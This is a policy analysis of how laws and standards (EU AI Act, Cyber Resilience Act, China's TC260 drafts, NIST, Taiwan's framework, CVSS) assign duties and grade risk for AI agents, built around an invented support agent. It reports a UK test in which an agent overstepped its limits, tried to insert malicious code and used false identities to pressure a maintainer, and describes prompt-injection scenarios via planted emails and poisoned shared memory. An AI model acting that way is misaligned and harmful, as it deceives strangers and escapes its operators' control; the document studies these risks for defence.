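Duties covering tools need to continue after the operator connects them. Anthropic points out that whoever runs a remotely hosted tool can change its behaviour after the customer has approved it, whereas a locally installed tool stays at a version the customer can inspect. A rule might require operators to vet every tool once, but an operator that complied could still be using a tool that became malicious a month later. Honest providers can announce their changes, but the operator also has to limit what each tool receives because dishonest providers won't.

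China's May policy separates decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. The user keeps the final say over all of them. Requiring a person's approval suits a large refund, but it would be a bad way to handle every risk, because a clerk with two hundred approvals to give in a morning will soon stop reading them.

The planned Chinese standard would give manufacturers, developers and operators a shared duty. This covers every stage, but after a failure each party can blame the others. TC260's July practice guide avoids this by addressing the people and organisations that deploy agents, and NIST plans separate overlays for organisations that use agents and for developers. Separate documents are clearer for each reader, but they can leave out a party such as the tool provider. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response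 Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents stressed the need for clear responsibilities across vendors and their partners.

### A coding agent sold in the EU

Suppose a company sells a coding agent in the EU as a program that developers install. The agent runs on another company's model, and the accounting firm buys the agent to work on its own accounting software.

The seller should first check whether the agent is high-risk under the AI Act, because the Act's cybersecurity duty for AI systems applies only to high-risk ones. Nannini and colleagues match common kinds of agent to the laws they trigger, and they list no high-risk trigger for coding agents. The agent would become high-risk if the seller added a feature that ranks job applicants by their test programs, since recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk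 agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced.

Only Article 50 of the AI Act applies to an ordinary coding agent. It requires telling people they are dealing with an AI and marking synthetic content, neither of which makes code safer. The draft standard prEN 18282 flags open-ended code execution as a risk, according to Nannini and colleagues, but it supports the Act's duty for high-risk systems, so the seller of an ordinary coding agent could lawfully ignore it.

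The security duties come from the Cyber Resilience Act, which applies separately to the installed agent and the accounting software because each is a software product. The seller is the manufacturer of the agent, and the accounting firm is the manufacturer of the accounting software. If the seller offered the agent only through a browser, the agent would generally fall outside the Act, but the accounting software would still be covered.

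| Party | Role in law | Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model, AI Act | Documentation for firms that build on the model; more for the most powerful models, including security | 2 August 2025 |
| Seller of the coding agent | Provider of an AI system, AI Act | Transparency under Article 50 | 2 August 2026 for new systems |
| Seller of the coding agent | Manufacturer of the agent, Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents; secure design and security updates | Reporting: 11 September 2026; the rest: 11 December 2027 |
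| Accounting firm | Manufacturer of the accounting software, Cyber Resilience Act | The same duties for its own product, including AI-written code | The same dates |
| Seller, if the agent ranks job applicants | Provider of a high-risk system, AI Act | The full high-risk requirements, including cybersecurity | 2 December 2027 |

The date in the last row comes from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk duties on listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for those on AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The delay does not affect ordinary coding agents, because they had no high-risk duties.

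The two Acts also have separate sets of standards, all still in preparation. ETSI's work for the Cyber Resilience Act includes seventeen standards for specific product types. Nannini and colleagues' examples include browsers, firewalls and routers, but no coding tools. A seller whose agent ranks applicants would need to satisfy both Acts. The Cyber Resilience Act reduces the duplication. A high-risk product that meets its requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity duty, as long as the maker's declaration of conformity shows the level of protection the AI Act requires.

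This assignment of duties is mostly sensible. The accounting firm can test the code before shipping it, even though it can't stop the coding agent from writing weak login checks. The arrangement will work less well if the agent writes more code than the firm can test.

### People who never chose the agent

The parties discussed so far all chose to build, sell or use an agent, but agents can also harm people who made no such choice. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave advanced agents a cybersecurity exercise. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took unauthorised actions against real projects and people in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found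 no resulting harm. Because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, the results don't give a failure rate for products on sale. The incident still shows how a stranger can end up dealing with someone else's agent.

The incident practices that NIST and two other US agencies published in October do not clearly cover such a person. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a control incident by the limits the operator placed on the agent, explicitly or implicitly. If the operator set no limit on contacting strangers, it could argue that the agent broke no limit by pestering a maintainer. The definition also excludes actions that result from prompt injection, even though they would harm the maintainer just as much. Parnes (2026), who co-founded a security company, argues in *NIST published the script for rogue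 AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. This criticism goes a little far, since the practices recommend channels through which outsiders can report problems. But a maintainer can use such a channel only after finding out whose agent it is.

China's May policy has the same gap because it reserves the right to know and the final decision for the user, which excludes the maintainer. In January, NIST asked how to manage an agent's dealings with people who aren't using it, but its request imposed no requirements.

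A drafter can close much of the gap by defining an affected person as anyone the agent's actions reach, whether or not they use it, and by giving the operator duties towards that person. The standard could require the agent's messages to strangers to name the operator and give a contact who can stop the agent. A laboratory could test this by writing to the contact as a stranger, asking for the agent to be stopped, and timing how long it takes to stop.

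## Choosing what to grade: the model, the application or the action

Before setting risk levels, a drafter has to decide what the levels apply to. The question hardly arises for a connected camera, because its hardware, software and use are all part of a single product. The support agent consists of a model that many other products share, an application with a stated purpose, a setting for how much it may do on its own, and the individual actions it takes. A standard can grade any of these, but each choice fails in a different way when the system is general-purpose.

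### The model

Grading models gives a regulator fewer things to supervise, because thousands of agents may run on one model. A weakness in that model can also affect every product built on it. EU law regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities and AI systems by the risks they pose, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

In practice, the EU first measures a model's capability by the amount of computation used to train it. A general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations or if the Commission designates it, as Nannini and colleagues explain. Its developer then has extra duties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

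An operation is a single addition or multiplication. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ threshold. Training it on two trillion more tokens would raise the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵, over the threshold, though few users would notice any difference.

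The threshold is practical because the developer can calculate the figure before training ends, and there is little room to dispute it. It is a reasonable filter for deciding which models to examine more closely, and the AI Act uses it that way, as a presumption that a developer can try to rebut.

The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor measure of its danger, though. Training methods improve, so later developers get the same ability from less computation. A developer can also pass on much of a large model's skill by training a small model on its outputs, which takes little computation. And training computation doesn't account for how long an agent's model may work on each problem or which tools it can call, both of which affect the agent's abilities.

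Some developers test for dangerous abilities directly. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar policies. These thresholds measure danger more directly than a count of operations does, but the developer writes them, runs the tests and can revise both. Tests can also miss abilities that users later bring out with better tools. An industry draft, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association's *Artificial intelligence—Agent capability grading and evaluation method* (2026),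 grades the capability of the whole agent rather than the model alone.

Compute and capability thresholds are little help with the support agent because they target catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon. A model far below those thresholds can still send twenty refunds to a stranger. A less capable model may even be riskier for the mailbox, if planted instructions fool it more easily. But the same model does almost no harm in the nightly script that files emails into folders.

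The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) sensibly concludes from this that an organisation must authorise and monitor each instance of an agent, even though its agents may all share one model and that model's weaknesses. A grade for the model can indicate a shared weakness, but the harm that weakness causes depends on where the model is deployed.

### The application

The EU's other method grades the application by its purpose. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The unacceptable level consists of nine banned practices, and the high level has the strictest obligations.

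The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, describe two routes into the high-risk level. One is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices, if an outside body has to assess the product. The other is a closed list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
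- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only certain uses within each area count. A provider can also remove a listed system from the class by showing that it does a minor job, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a person's decision. Systems that profile people can't be removed this way.

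The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The consultation closed on 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The vendor expects the authorities to start from the Commission's interpretation.

Every entry on the list depends on the system's "intended purpose". As under the UK regulations, the evidence for that purpose is what the provider writes, which creates a loophole. Suppose a provider sells an office agent for "any task on your computer", but clause 14 of its terms of service prohibits using it for recruitment. An accounting firm buys the agent, gives it forty job applications and asks for the best five. If clause 14 determines the intended purpose, the provider avoids the high-risk duties and the applicants lose the protection.

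The draft guidelines close part of this loophole by taking all of the maker's materials together. If those materials present a system as broadly useful and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will deem those uses part of the system's purpose, in particular where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service doesn't work if the maker's examples or advertising promote the excluded use. The office agent would almost certainly be high-risk if the company's website showed a manager ranking applicants with it. A coding agent whose maker describes it only as a tool for software would not be high-risk, but that could change if the maker started to advertise it for everything.

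A maker that clearly excludes recruitment in all its materials can still avoid the duties for high-risk systems, which may then pass to the customer. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The accounting firm would have to document and assess a system that it did not build and cannot inspect. It might not realise this, since all it did was type a request. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which will need to make clear whether one employee's request is enough to change a system's purpose.

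Counting a maker's silence against it is a good rule, because the maker knows best what its product can do. But the rule mostly affects what makers write, because the draft calls for clear and coherent descriptions of a system's limits without requiring a technical barrier behind them. A security standard could require the product to enforce whatever its maker excludes. If the maker excludes screening applicants, for example, a laboratory could test the product by giving the agent forty invented applications and asking for the best five. Determined customers would find ways round the barrier, but it would stop those who never read the exclusion.

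Makers can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting the work among several agents. If one agent reads the applications, another scores them and a third drafts the invitations, the European Commission would assess them as a single system, because their linked actions serve one high-risk purpose. Adding a person who approves the result doesn't change the class either, because the Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for.

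A closed list also leaves out whatever its drafters did not think of or could not agree on. EPD, a group that works on democracy, criticises the Act's reliance on intention for this reason in its *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026). It finds it very difficult to bring election-related AI into the high-risk class, and notes that even the microtargeting of political advertisements hardly fits the definitions.

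The larger gap for a security standard is that the list concerns health, safety and fundamental rights, and does little about theft or insecure code. According to Nannini and colleagues, a customer service agent that pays refunds becomes high-risk only if it forms part of decisions on credit or insurance. The refund tool does not affect the agent's classification, even though a thief would target it.

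An agent's stated purpose can also differ from what it can do. Mondaq's analysis of China's agent policy gives the example of a service agent that should only look up orders but issues refunds because someone gave it too many permissions. A grade based on its stated purpose would rate its risk as low.

The timing of the grade is also a problem, because a provider has to classify its system before selling it, but an operator can connect new tools at any time afterwards. According to Legal 500, the Act's transitional rule means that a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Connecting an agent to a payment service could make it far more dangerous, but its maker might not regard that as a design change.

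China's May 2026 opinion on agents also grades applications, mainly by sector. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators decide where agents may operate and can require filing, testing and recalls. Entertainment and office work are regulated more lightly, through self-assessment, reporting, and supervision by platforms and industry bodies. Geopolitechs expects an office agent to need mainly user authorisation, privacy protection, logs and company controls, while an agent for medical diagnosis would face certification and audits. The support agent would presumably count as office work, even though it can alter accounting software that other companies use. TC260's draft five-level grading method also grades applications.

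### The degree of autonomy

A third approach is to grade agents by how much they do without a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, defines five levels by the user's remaining role.

| Level | User's role | Division of work | The support agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and the agent helps on request | A clerk asks for a draft reply, edits it and sends it |
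| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan and work together | An engineer and the agent repair the invoice export between them |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for knowledge or preferences | The agent handles a complaint but asks which refund policy applies |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone except at risky or pre-selected steps | A clerk approves refunds above €100 |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything while the user can watch and stop it | Nobody approves anything, but a manager can switch the agent off |

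ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary, has a longer scale for all kinds of automated system, running from 0 to 6: no automation, assistance, partial automation, conditional automation, high automation, full automation and autonomy. A level 5 system can carry out its whole mission without outside intervention. A level 6 system could also change its own goals or field of use without oversight, an idea Nannini and colleagues dismissed as science fiction in April 2026. Their judgement looks less certain since the British exercise in July, when some agents strayed from their assignment and acted against real software projects.

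Autonomy affects risk. At level 5 a hostile email can lead to a payment before anyone has seen it, while at level 1 the attacker must also fool a clerk. But *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability and surroundings, which makes it awkward to grade. In a single morning the support agent might file mail at level 5, issue large refunds at level 4 and work on code with an engineer at level 2. If the standard uses the highest level the product allows, nearly every agent with an "approve automatically" button will get a 5. If it uses the most common level, the grade will reflect the mail filing but not the refunds.

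The level on paper may also be wrong. A clerk who approves every refund without reading it is an observer, whatever the settings show.

Letting human approval lower an agent's grade can also be circular. If the lower grade removes the duty to have human approval, the operator could drop the approval and keep the grade. The Commission's draft avoids this because, under the AI Act, oversight is a duty that follows from the high-risk class. A drafter can treat autonomy the same way by grading the refunds first and then requiring that large ones happen at level 4 or below.

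### The action

China's May opinion in effect grades actions by dividing decisions into three tiers: those reserved for the user, those that need the user's authorisation, and those left to the agent. Clause 6 sets out the tiers but does not assign any particular decision to them. Geopolitechs lists some of the questions this leaves to product makers, such as whether an agent may pay for things, delete files or write to customers by itself.

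The clause does imply one way to sort actions. Users keep the final decision even over what the agent does alone, and they can have that over a finished action only if it can be undone. By this test, filing an email belongs in the autonomous tier because anyone can move it back, but transferring money to a stranger's account does not, because the firm may never recover it.

Because reversibility alone is too crude a measure, a drafter would normally also consider the value at stake and the reach of the action (how many people or systems it affects). A €30 refund may be hard to recover, but the loss is small and involves one customer. A weakened login check is easy to repair while it is still on the firm's own machines, but once a thousand customers have installed it, the repair is slow and some of them may already have lost data. The edit is the same before and after release, so the strict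 grade belongs on the release step.

Mondaq's *如何在AI智能体的部署中针对高风险动作设置审批节点*, a practitioner's guide for Chinese companies, grades actions by their risk, the sensitivity of the data, the effect on outsiders, reversibility, ethical risk and legal consequences. Actions in the lowest class, such as public searches and rough drafts, can run automatically. Higher classes cover sensitive data, messages and commitments to outsiders, money, changes to live systems, and actions that affect someone's major interests, such as ranking job applicants. The guide recommends that no agent complete a refund from start to finish, delete logs or raise its own permissions.

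The advice on logs is sound, since an agent rarely needs to delete them and the firm would lose its evidence if it did. The advice on refunds is too strict for small sums. The guide calls for double or special approval before money moves, but two employees' time costs more than a €5 refund. It would be better to require that approval only above a set amount.

Action grading works best with narrow tools. The refund tool takes an amount and an account number, so ordinary software can read both and apply a rule in a fraction of a second. A tool that edits any file is harder to grade this way, because changing the colour of a button and removing a login check are both edits. An operator can grade such a tool by the worst thing it allows, but then nearly all coding work gets the top grade. The operator can also have a second model judge each edit, but this adds cost and delay, and the planted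 text that fooled the first model may fool the second. Where possible, it is better to divide the tool so that the one the agent normally uses cannot edit the login code.

Judging actions also takes people's time. Suppose the support agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day and a person needs three minutes to judge one. If the rules refer 2 percent of the calls to a person, the work takes two hours a day. At 20 percent it takes 20 hours, which is nearly three full-time jobs. Tired reviewers would soon approve calls without checking them properly, as the Mondaq guide warns, so strict rules can provide less control than moderate ones.

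Steps that are each permitted can also add up to harm. If the agent may refund up to €50 by itself, 400 refunds of that size would cost the firm €20,000 without breaking the rule. Mondaq's analysis of the May policy describes a plausible case in which an attacker plants a false refund policy in a memory that several service agents share, and all of them pay out on it. An easy remedy is to keep a running total and limit it to €500 a day across all the agents, so that the firm would lose at most €500 before someone had to look.

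The risks of different kinds of action are harder to add up. The support agent is allowed to read customer records, write summaries and answer mail. If it does all three for the wrong person, it leaks the customer list, and a limit on money won't prevent that. The software around the model would have to track what the agent reads during a task and give any outgoing message a higher risk grade once private records are involved. Code edits can combine in the same way. One edit might add a shortcut past the login for debugging, and a later one might delete the test that would have caught it.

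No one can list every harmful sequence of actions in advance. Anthropic's agent that passed on a message through a calendar invitation used one that its operator had presumably never considered. Before switching an agent on, the operator therefore also needs to consider the worst result that the agent's permissions could produce together.

### Four grades for the support agent

The methods' grades differ most clearly when the firm changes the agent's job but keeps its model. In one version, the agent only drafts replies when a clerk asks. In another, it reads the mail, pays refunds, and edits and releases code without approval. In a third, it advises whether private individuals are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, and a clerk approves each decision.

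| Version | Model | Purpose, under the AI Act | Autonomy | Most serious single action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies | Same for all three | Not high-risk | Level 1 | Low: writes a draft |
| Pays refunds and releases code | Same for all three | Not high-risk | Level 5 | High: sends money and changes customers' software |
| Advises on credit | Same for all three | High-risk | Level 4 | Low: writes a recommendation |

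Grading the model would give all of these the same grade. Grading by purpose would give the first two the same grade, although one could empty an account and the other could at worst embarrass a clerk. Grading by autonomy would rank those two correctly, but it would also give a 5 to an agent that sorts mail all day with nobody watching.

Grading by action misses unfairness that appears only across many decisions. Each of the credit adviser's recommendations is a few lines of text that a clerk can reject, but if the model is biased against some group, it may harm hundreds of people. The Mondaq guide deals with this by putting actions that affect people's major interests in a separate class, which in effect takes the application's purpose into account again. The AI Act's distinctions can be oddly narrow here, since the same adviser would not be high-risk if it assessed only companies.

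A security standard should first grade an agent by the actions its permissions allow, both separately and in combination. A listed purpose, such as credit or recruitment, can then raise the grade but never lower it. Model grades are still useful for deciding how much testing the developer must do and what it must tell the firms that build on the model. Grading by action means that the operator has to regrade the agent whenever it adds a tool, because only the operator knows what it has connected.

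## Turning likelihood and harm into a grade

A standard that grades an agent by the actions its permissions allow still needs a way to assign a level to each possible harm. The usual method is to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, then look up the level in a table. An advantage of this method is that other people can follow the reasoning afterwards. But the table can rank risks in the wrong order even when both estimates are right, and for agents the estimates are often little better than guesses.

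### TC260's draft method

TC260 issued its draft *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* on 15 July 2026 (Mok, 2026). China Briefing, a consultancy's news service, says the draft is for developers and operators of AI applications. National standards of this type are usually recommended, not mandatory, though China Briefing thinks state-owned enterprises and regulated industries may ask for conformity in tenders.

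The assessor first classifies the application by scenario, task and intelligence capability. The scenario is the sector and setting, such as finance, health care or public services. The task is what the AI does there, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something by itself. Intelligence capability is how able and how autonomous the system is. The support agent doesn't fit a single task, because it generates content when it answers mail and acts on its own when it pays refunds and edits code. A careful assessor would record both tasks.

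An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. The assessor estimates the likelihood and severity of the risks and assigns one of five levels, which China Briefing translates as low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. The highest result determines the overall level.

An invented assessment of the support agent, with refunds limited to €500 a day, might look like this:

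| Harm | Domain | Likelihood | Severity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives a customer the wrong invoice date | Information | High | Very small | Low |
| A planted email triggers refunds up to the daily limit | Cyber systems | High | Small | General |
| The agent treats complaints in poor English more harshly | Ethics | Medium | Medium | Relatively serious |
| A planted email weakens a login check that ships to a thousand customers | Cyber systems | Low | Very large | Major |

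The agent as a whole is therefore "major". Averaging the four levels would have put it between "general" and "relatively serious", and the firm could have lowered the average further by listing more trivial risks. The strictest-result rule prevents this and also shows the firm what to change. If the agent loses the right to release code, its grade falls by one level.

TC260's January draft guide on AI applications uses the same five levels and links them to a second scale, which measures how mature an organisation's AI security is. Every organisation that builds or runs the application should have a maturity level at least as high as the application's grade. If the software house that built the support agent falls short, it has to improve or the accounting firm has to replace it, and either could be expensive.

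The English sources probably give the wrong year for the close of comments. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* both give 13 September 2027, and China Briefing reads the 14-month window as a sign that the committee expects a lot of input from industry. But 13 September 2026 is sixty days after the draft came out, which is a normal comment period for a Chinese national standard. TC260 allowed only two weeks for two practice guides it circulated later in July 2026, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines Addressing AI Browser Security*. If 2027 is a misprint, as is most likely, the consultation has closed.

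### What happened to scale

The draft grew out of version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025. That version based grades on the level of intelligence and the application's nature and scale (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). TC260 invited organisations to help draft the grading standard ten days after publishing the framework. The five levels also come from the framework. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* translates them as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious, but other translations may use different names.

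The July draft still classifies by intelligence and the nature of the application (now called the scenario). It adds task and drops scale, presumably because the number of people affected now counts towards severity. That would be an improvement, because counting users would make the support agent look minor. It has only a handful of users inside the firm, but a weakened login check would affect a thousand companies that never used the agent.

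A more capable agent can do more severe harm, but it may also be harder to fool, which makes some attacks less likely. An assessor who raises the grade once for capability and again for the worse harm it allows counts the same fact twice. It is safer to use capability to help find risks, and then let it affect the grade only through each risk's likelihood and severity.

Sheehan and Singer describe the framework's grading system as "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and note that regulators are meant to adapt it to their sectors. TC260 has since asked for help with sector documents for finance, health care and broadcasting, according to China Briefing. Knowledge of each sector should make the grades more accurate, but an agent sold to both banks and hospitals could end up with a separate grade for each.

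### Methods that leave out likelihood

US federal agencies have graded their computer systems for two decades without estimating likelihood at all. Under FIPS 199, a NIST standard from 2004, an agency considers how much harm would follow from a loss of confidentiality (outsiders read the data), integrity (someone changes or destroys it) or availability (nobody can use it). Limited harm counts as low impact, serious harm as moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm as high. For an agency running something like the support agent, the result might be:

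SC = {(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, high), (availability, low)}

SC stands for security category. A companion standard, FIPS 200, uses the highest of the three values, so the system is high-impact and needs the strictest baseline of controls. This resembles TC260's rule, except that a low probability of harm cannot lower the grade.

On 7 July, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026) set out an AI risk classification framework, *人工智慧風險分類框架*, for each industry's regulators to follow when they write their rules. A regulator lists how its industry uses AI, checks each use against twenty kinds of risk, assesses the harm and chooses a response. One of the twenty risks is that an agent exceeds its authority. The framework's examples of serious harm from this include unauthorised financial transactions that cause heavy losses, and agents that trigger one another until services fail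 and nobody can easily stop them.

For each risk, the regulator grades the use as high-risk if it could seriously harm national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment, even if no such harm has ever occurred. The regulator must ignore existing laws and safeguards when grading, and then judges whether they cover the risk fully, partly or hardly at all. This order prevents human approval from lowering a grade, which would be circular.

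It also means that the €500 limit on the support agent's refunds doesn't count in its favour. A regulator who imagines the agent without the limit may well call it high-risk. In Taiwan the consequences of that grade are moderate. The regulator must require warnings, settle who is liable, and set up redress, compensation or insurance. Where a high grade brings costlier duties, it would be fairer to count a limit, provided that the agent can't change it and the standard requires the operator to keep it.

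The Taiwanese regulator may also answer "hard to judge", which is an honest answer for many agents. It must then monitor the use, collect data and opinions from those affected, and assess the use again in the next round. A drafter who borrows this option should add a deadline so that regulators don't use it to put off difficult cases.

### Methods that calculate a score

Security teams often want a number so that they know which flaw to fix first. The most common one comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a single flaw from 0 to 10. Version 4.0, from 2023, relies on a table of expert rankings, but the older version 3.1 has a formula that is easier to follow. For a flaw whose effects stay within one component, and which has some impact, it is:

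Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The other four abbreviations cover how the attacker reaches the system (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it needs (PR) and whether a user must act first (UI).

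The email that makes the support agent pay refunds arrives over the network (0.85) and needs no privileges (0.85) and no help from a user (0.85). An assessor might consider the attack simple (0.77). If the loss of integrity is high and confidentiality and availability are unaffected, impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60 and exploitability is 3.89, so the base score is 7.5, or "high". But if the email works only once in a hundred tries, another assessor could reasonably mark the attack as complex (0.44), which lowers the score to 5.9, or "medium".

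CVSS measures technical severity, but an agent can do harm without a technical flaw. In *Beyond CVSS*, a blog post for a security company, Barlow (2026) explains that firms can pay fixed rewards for reported bugs by CVSS score because ordinary bugs have stable effects on a system. Harmful output from an agent that remains technically secure doesn't fit that scheme.

OWASP has drafted an extension for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System. In version 0.5, from 2025, the assessor scores ten features such as autonomy, tool use and memory at 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds them up. The formula is:

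Score = (CVSS base score + total for the ten features) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

The multiplier depends on whether attackers already exploit the flaw. With a multiplier of 1, the refund flaw scores (7.5 + 7) ÷ 2 = 7.25 in an agent with a feature total of 7, and 5.75 in an agent with a total of 4. The difference between the two agents is reasonable, but both scores are lower than the flaw's CVSS score of 7.5. A team that kept ordinary bugs and agent bugs in one list would therefore rank the flaw lower in an agent than in ordinary software.

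Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, score risks instead of software flaws, and then turn the scores back into levels. An assessor gives 1 to 9 points each for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The formulas are:

Impact = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × affected users

Probability = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × exploitability + 0.2 × discoverability

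Experts set the weights by comparing the factors in pairs. They judged damage, for example, to be one and a half times as important as the number of users. An impact score above 7 is severe, and a probability score above 7 is frequent. A matrix then combines the impact and probability levels into a rating of high, medium or low risk.

Jia and colleagues tried this method on a search engine's chatbot that answered questions about fifty common medicines. Experts had judged that 22 percent of its answers could lead to serious harm or death. Damage and affected users get 9 points each, so impact is 9. Reproducibility gets 7, exploitability 8 and discoverability 6, so probability is 7.2 and the risk is high. Few people would disagree with that rating, so the example is a weak test of the method.

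The formula gives a risk more points for discoverability if it shows up easily in ordinary use, so a well-hidden risk counts as less probable. If the support agent weakened a login check without anyone noticing, the flaw would get a low discoverability score, even though unnoticed flaws last longer. Jia and colleagues leave catastrophic risks out of the three levels and refer them to specialists, because the causes are too complex and the uncertainty too deep. That is sensible, but a standard that does the same must name the specialists and specify when they take over.

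### How the tables go wrong

Suppose a grading table splits likelihood at 10 percent a year and puts every loss between €100,000 and €1 million in the same severity band. The accounting firm faces a 9 percent chance of losing €900,000 through a bad software release and an 11 percent chance of losing €110,000 through false refunds. The refunds get the higher grade because they are in the same severity band as the release but one likelihood band higher. A firm that followed the table would deal with the refunds first, even though their expected loss (the probability multiplied by the amount) is only €12,100, compared with €81,000 for the release.

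Narrower bands reduce the size of such reversals but don't remove them. In the matrix that Jia and colleagues use, a risk that scores 7 for both damage and affected users has an impact of exactly 7, which is still "medium". If the risk is frequent, one more point for damage raises its overall grade from medium to high.

The assessor can easily fix this by writing the estimates next to the grade and using them to rank the risks within a level and near its edges. Expected loss shouldn't replace the grade, however, because it can hide how severe a loss would be. A 1 percent chance of losing €8.1 million has the same expected loss as a 9 percent chance of losing €900,000, which is €81,000, but the larger loss could bankrupt the firm when the smaller one might not.

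Grading each risk separately also hides how the risks add up. For example, the support agent might have twenty independent ways to cause a serious leak, each with a 1 percent chance of happening in a year. If the table treats anything below 5 percent as unlikely, all twenty pass, even though the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. The strictest-result rule doesn't help, because all twenty results are "unlikely".

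Risks are seldom independent. If all twenty leaks depend on the same weakness to planted instructions, they may happen together. The chance of at least one leak could then be close to 1 percent, but the combined harm could be much worse. An assessor should therefore group risks by cause, estimate the chance of any harm in each group, and grade both the group and each risk in it.

The strictest-result rule has the opposite fault when a system can do almost anything. An office agent for "any task on your computer" could rank job applicants, move money or give medical advice. If the assessor grades every conceivable use, a single top-level use puts the agent at the top level, along with nearly every other general-purpose system. Regulators then can't use the levels to decide where to look first. Under TC260's maturity rule, even a small firm using such an agent to manage its calendar would need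 the highest level of AI security.

Grading mistakes also tend to raise the overall grade. Suppose an application belongs at the same level in all five of TC260's risk domains, and the assessor has an independent 10 percent chance of grading each domain too high. The overall grade will be too high 41 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.9⁵ is 0.41. Grading one domain too low doesn't lower the overall grade as long as another domain is graded correctly.

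Most of this problem goes away if the rule applies only to the uses and permissions that the operator has switched on. If the office agent cannot open the recruitment folder or the bank's website, those uses shouldn't count. The standard should also keep each domain's result alongside the overall level. An agent that is "major" only because it releases code needs strict controls on releases, but there is little reason to apply the strictest rules to the wording of its emails.

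### Likelihoods that nobody has measured

A car insurer can estimate the chance of a crash from the records of millions of drivers. Operators of AI agents rarely have comparable data, because the products are new, differ from one another and change often.

A clean record does not show that the risk is negligible. If the support agent has handled 60,000 emails in three months without a successful attack, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 60,000, or 1 in 20,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Since the agent handles 20,000 emails a month, it could still face an average of one successful attack a month. This estimate assumes that the firm would have noticed an attack and that future emails will resemble past ones.

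A hostile email that rarely works is still almost certain to succeed if an attacker sends it often enough. Sending more emails raises the chance of success without changing the underlying weakness, so if a standard doesn't specify whether "likelihood" means per attempt, per attacker or per year, the resulting ratings can't be compared.

Likelihood also depends on what an attacker can gain. If the firm raises the refund limit from €50 to €5,000, a successful attack costs the firm more, and attacks also become more frequent because the mailbox is now worth a criminal's time. An assessor who raises the severity but not the likelihood will underestimate the increase in risk.

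Estimating a range is more honest than making a single confident guess. An assessor might only be able to put the chance of a successful attack this year between 2 and 30 percent. If the table separates two likelihood levels at 10 percent, the agent should get the higher level until better evidence narrows the range. This gives the operator a reason to collect evidence, which a single guess does not.

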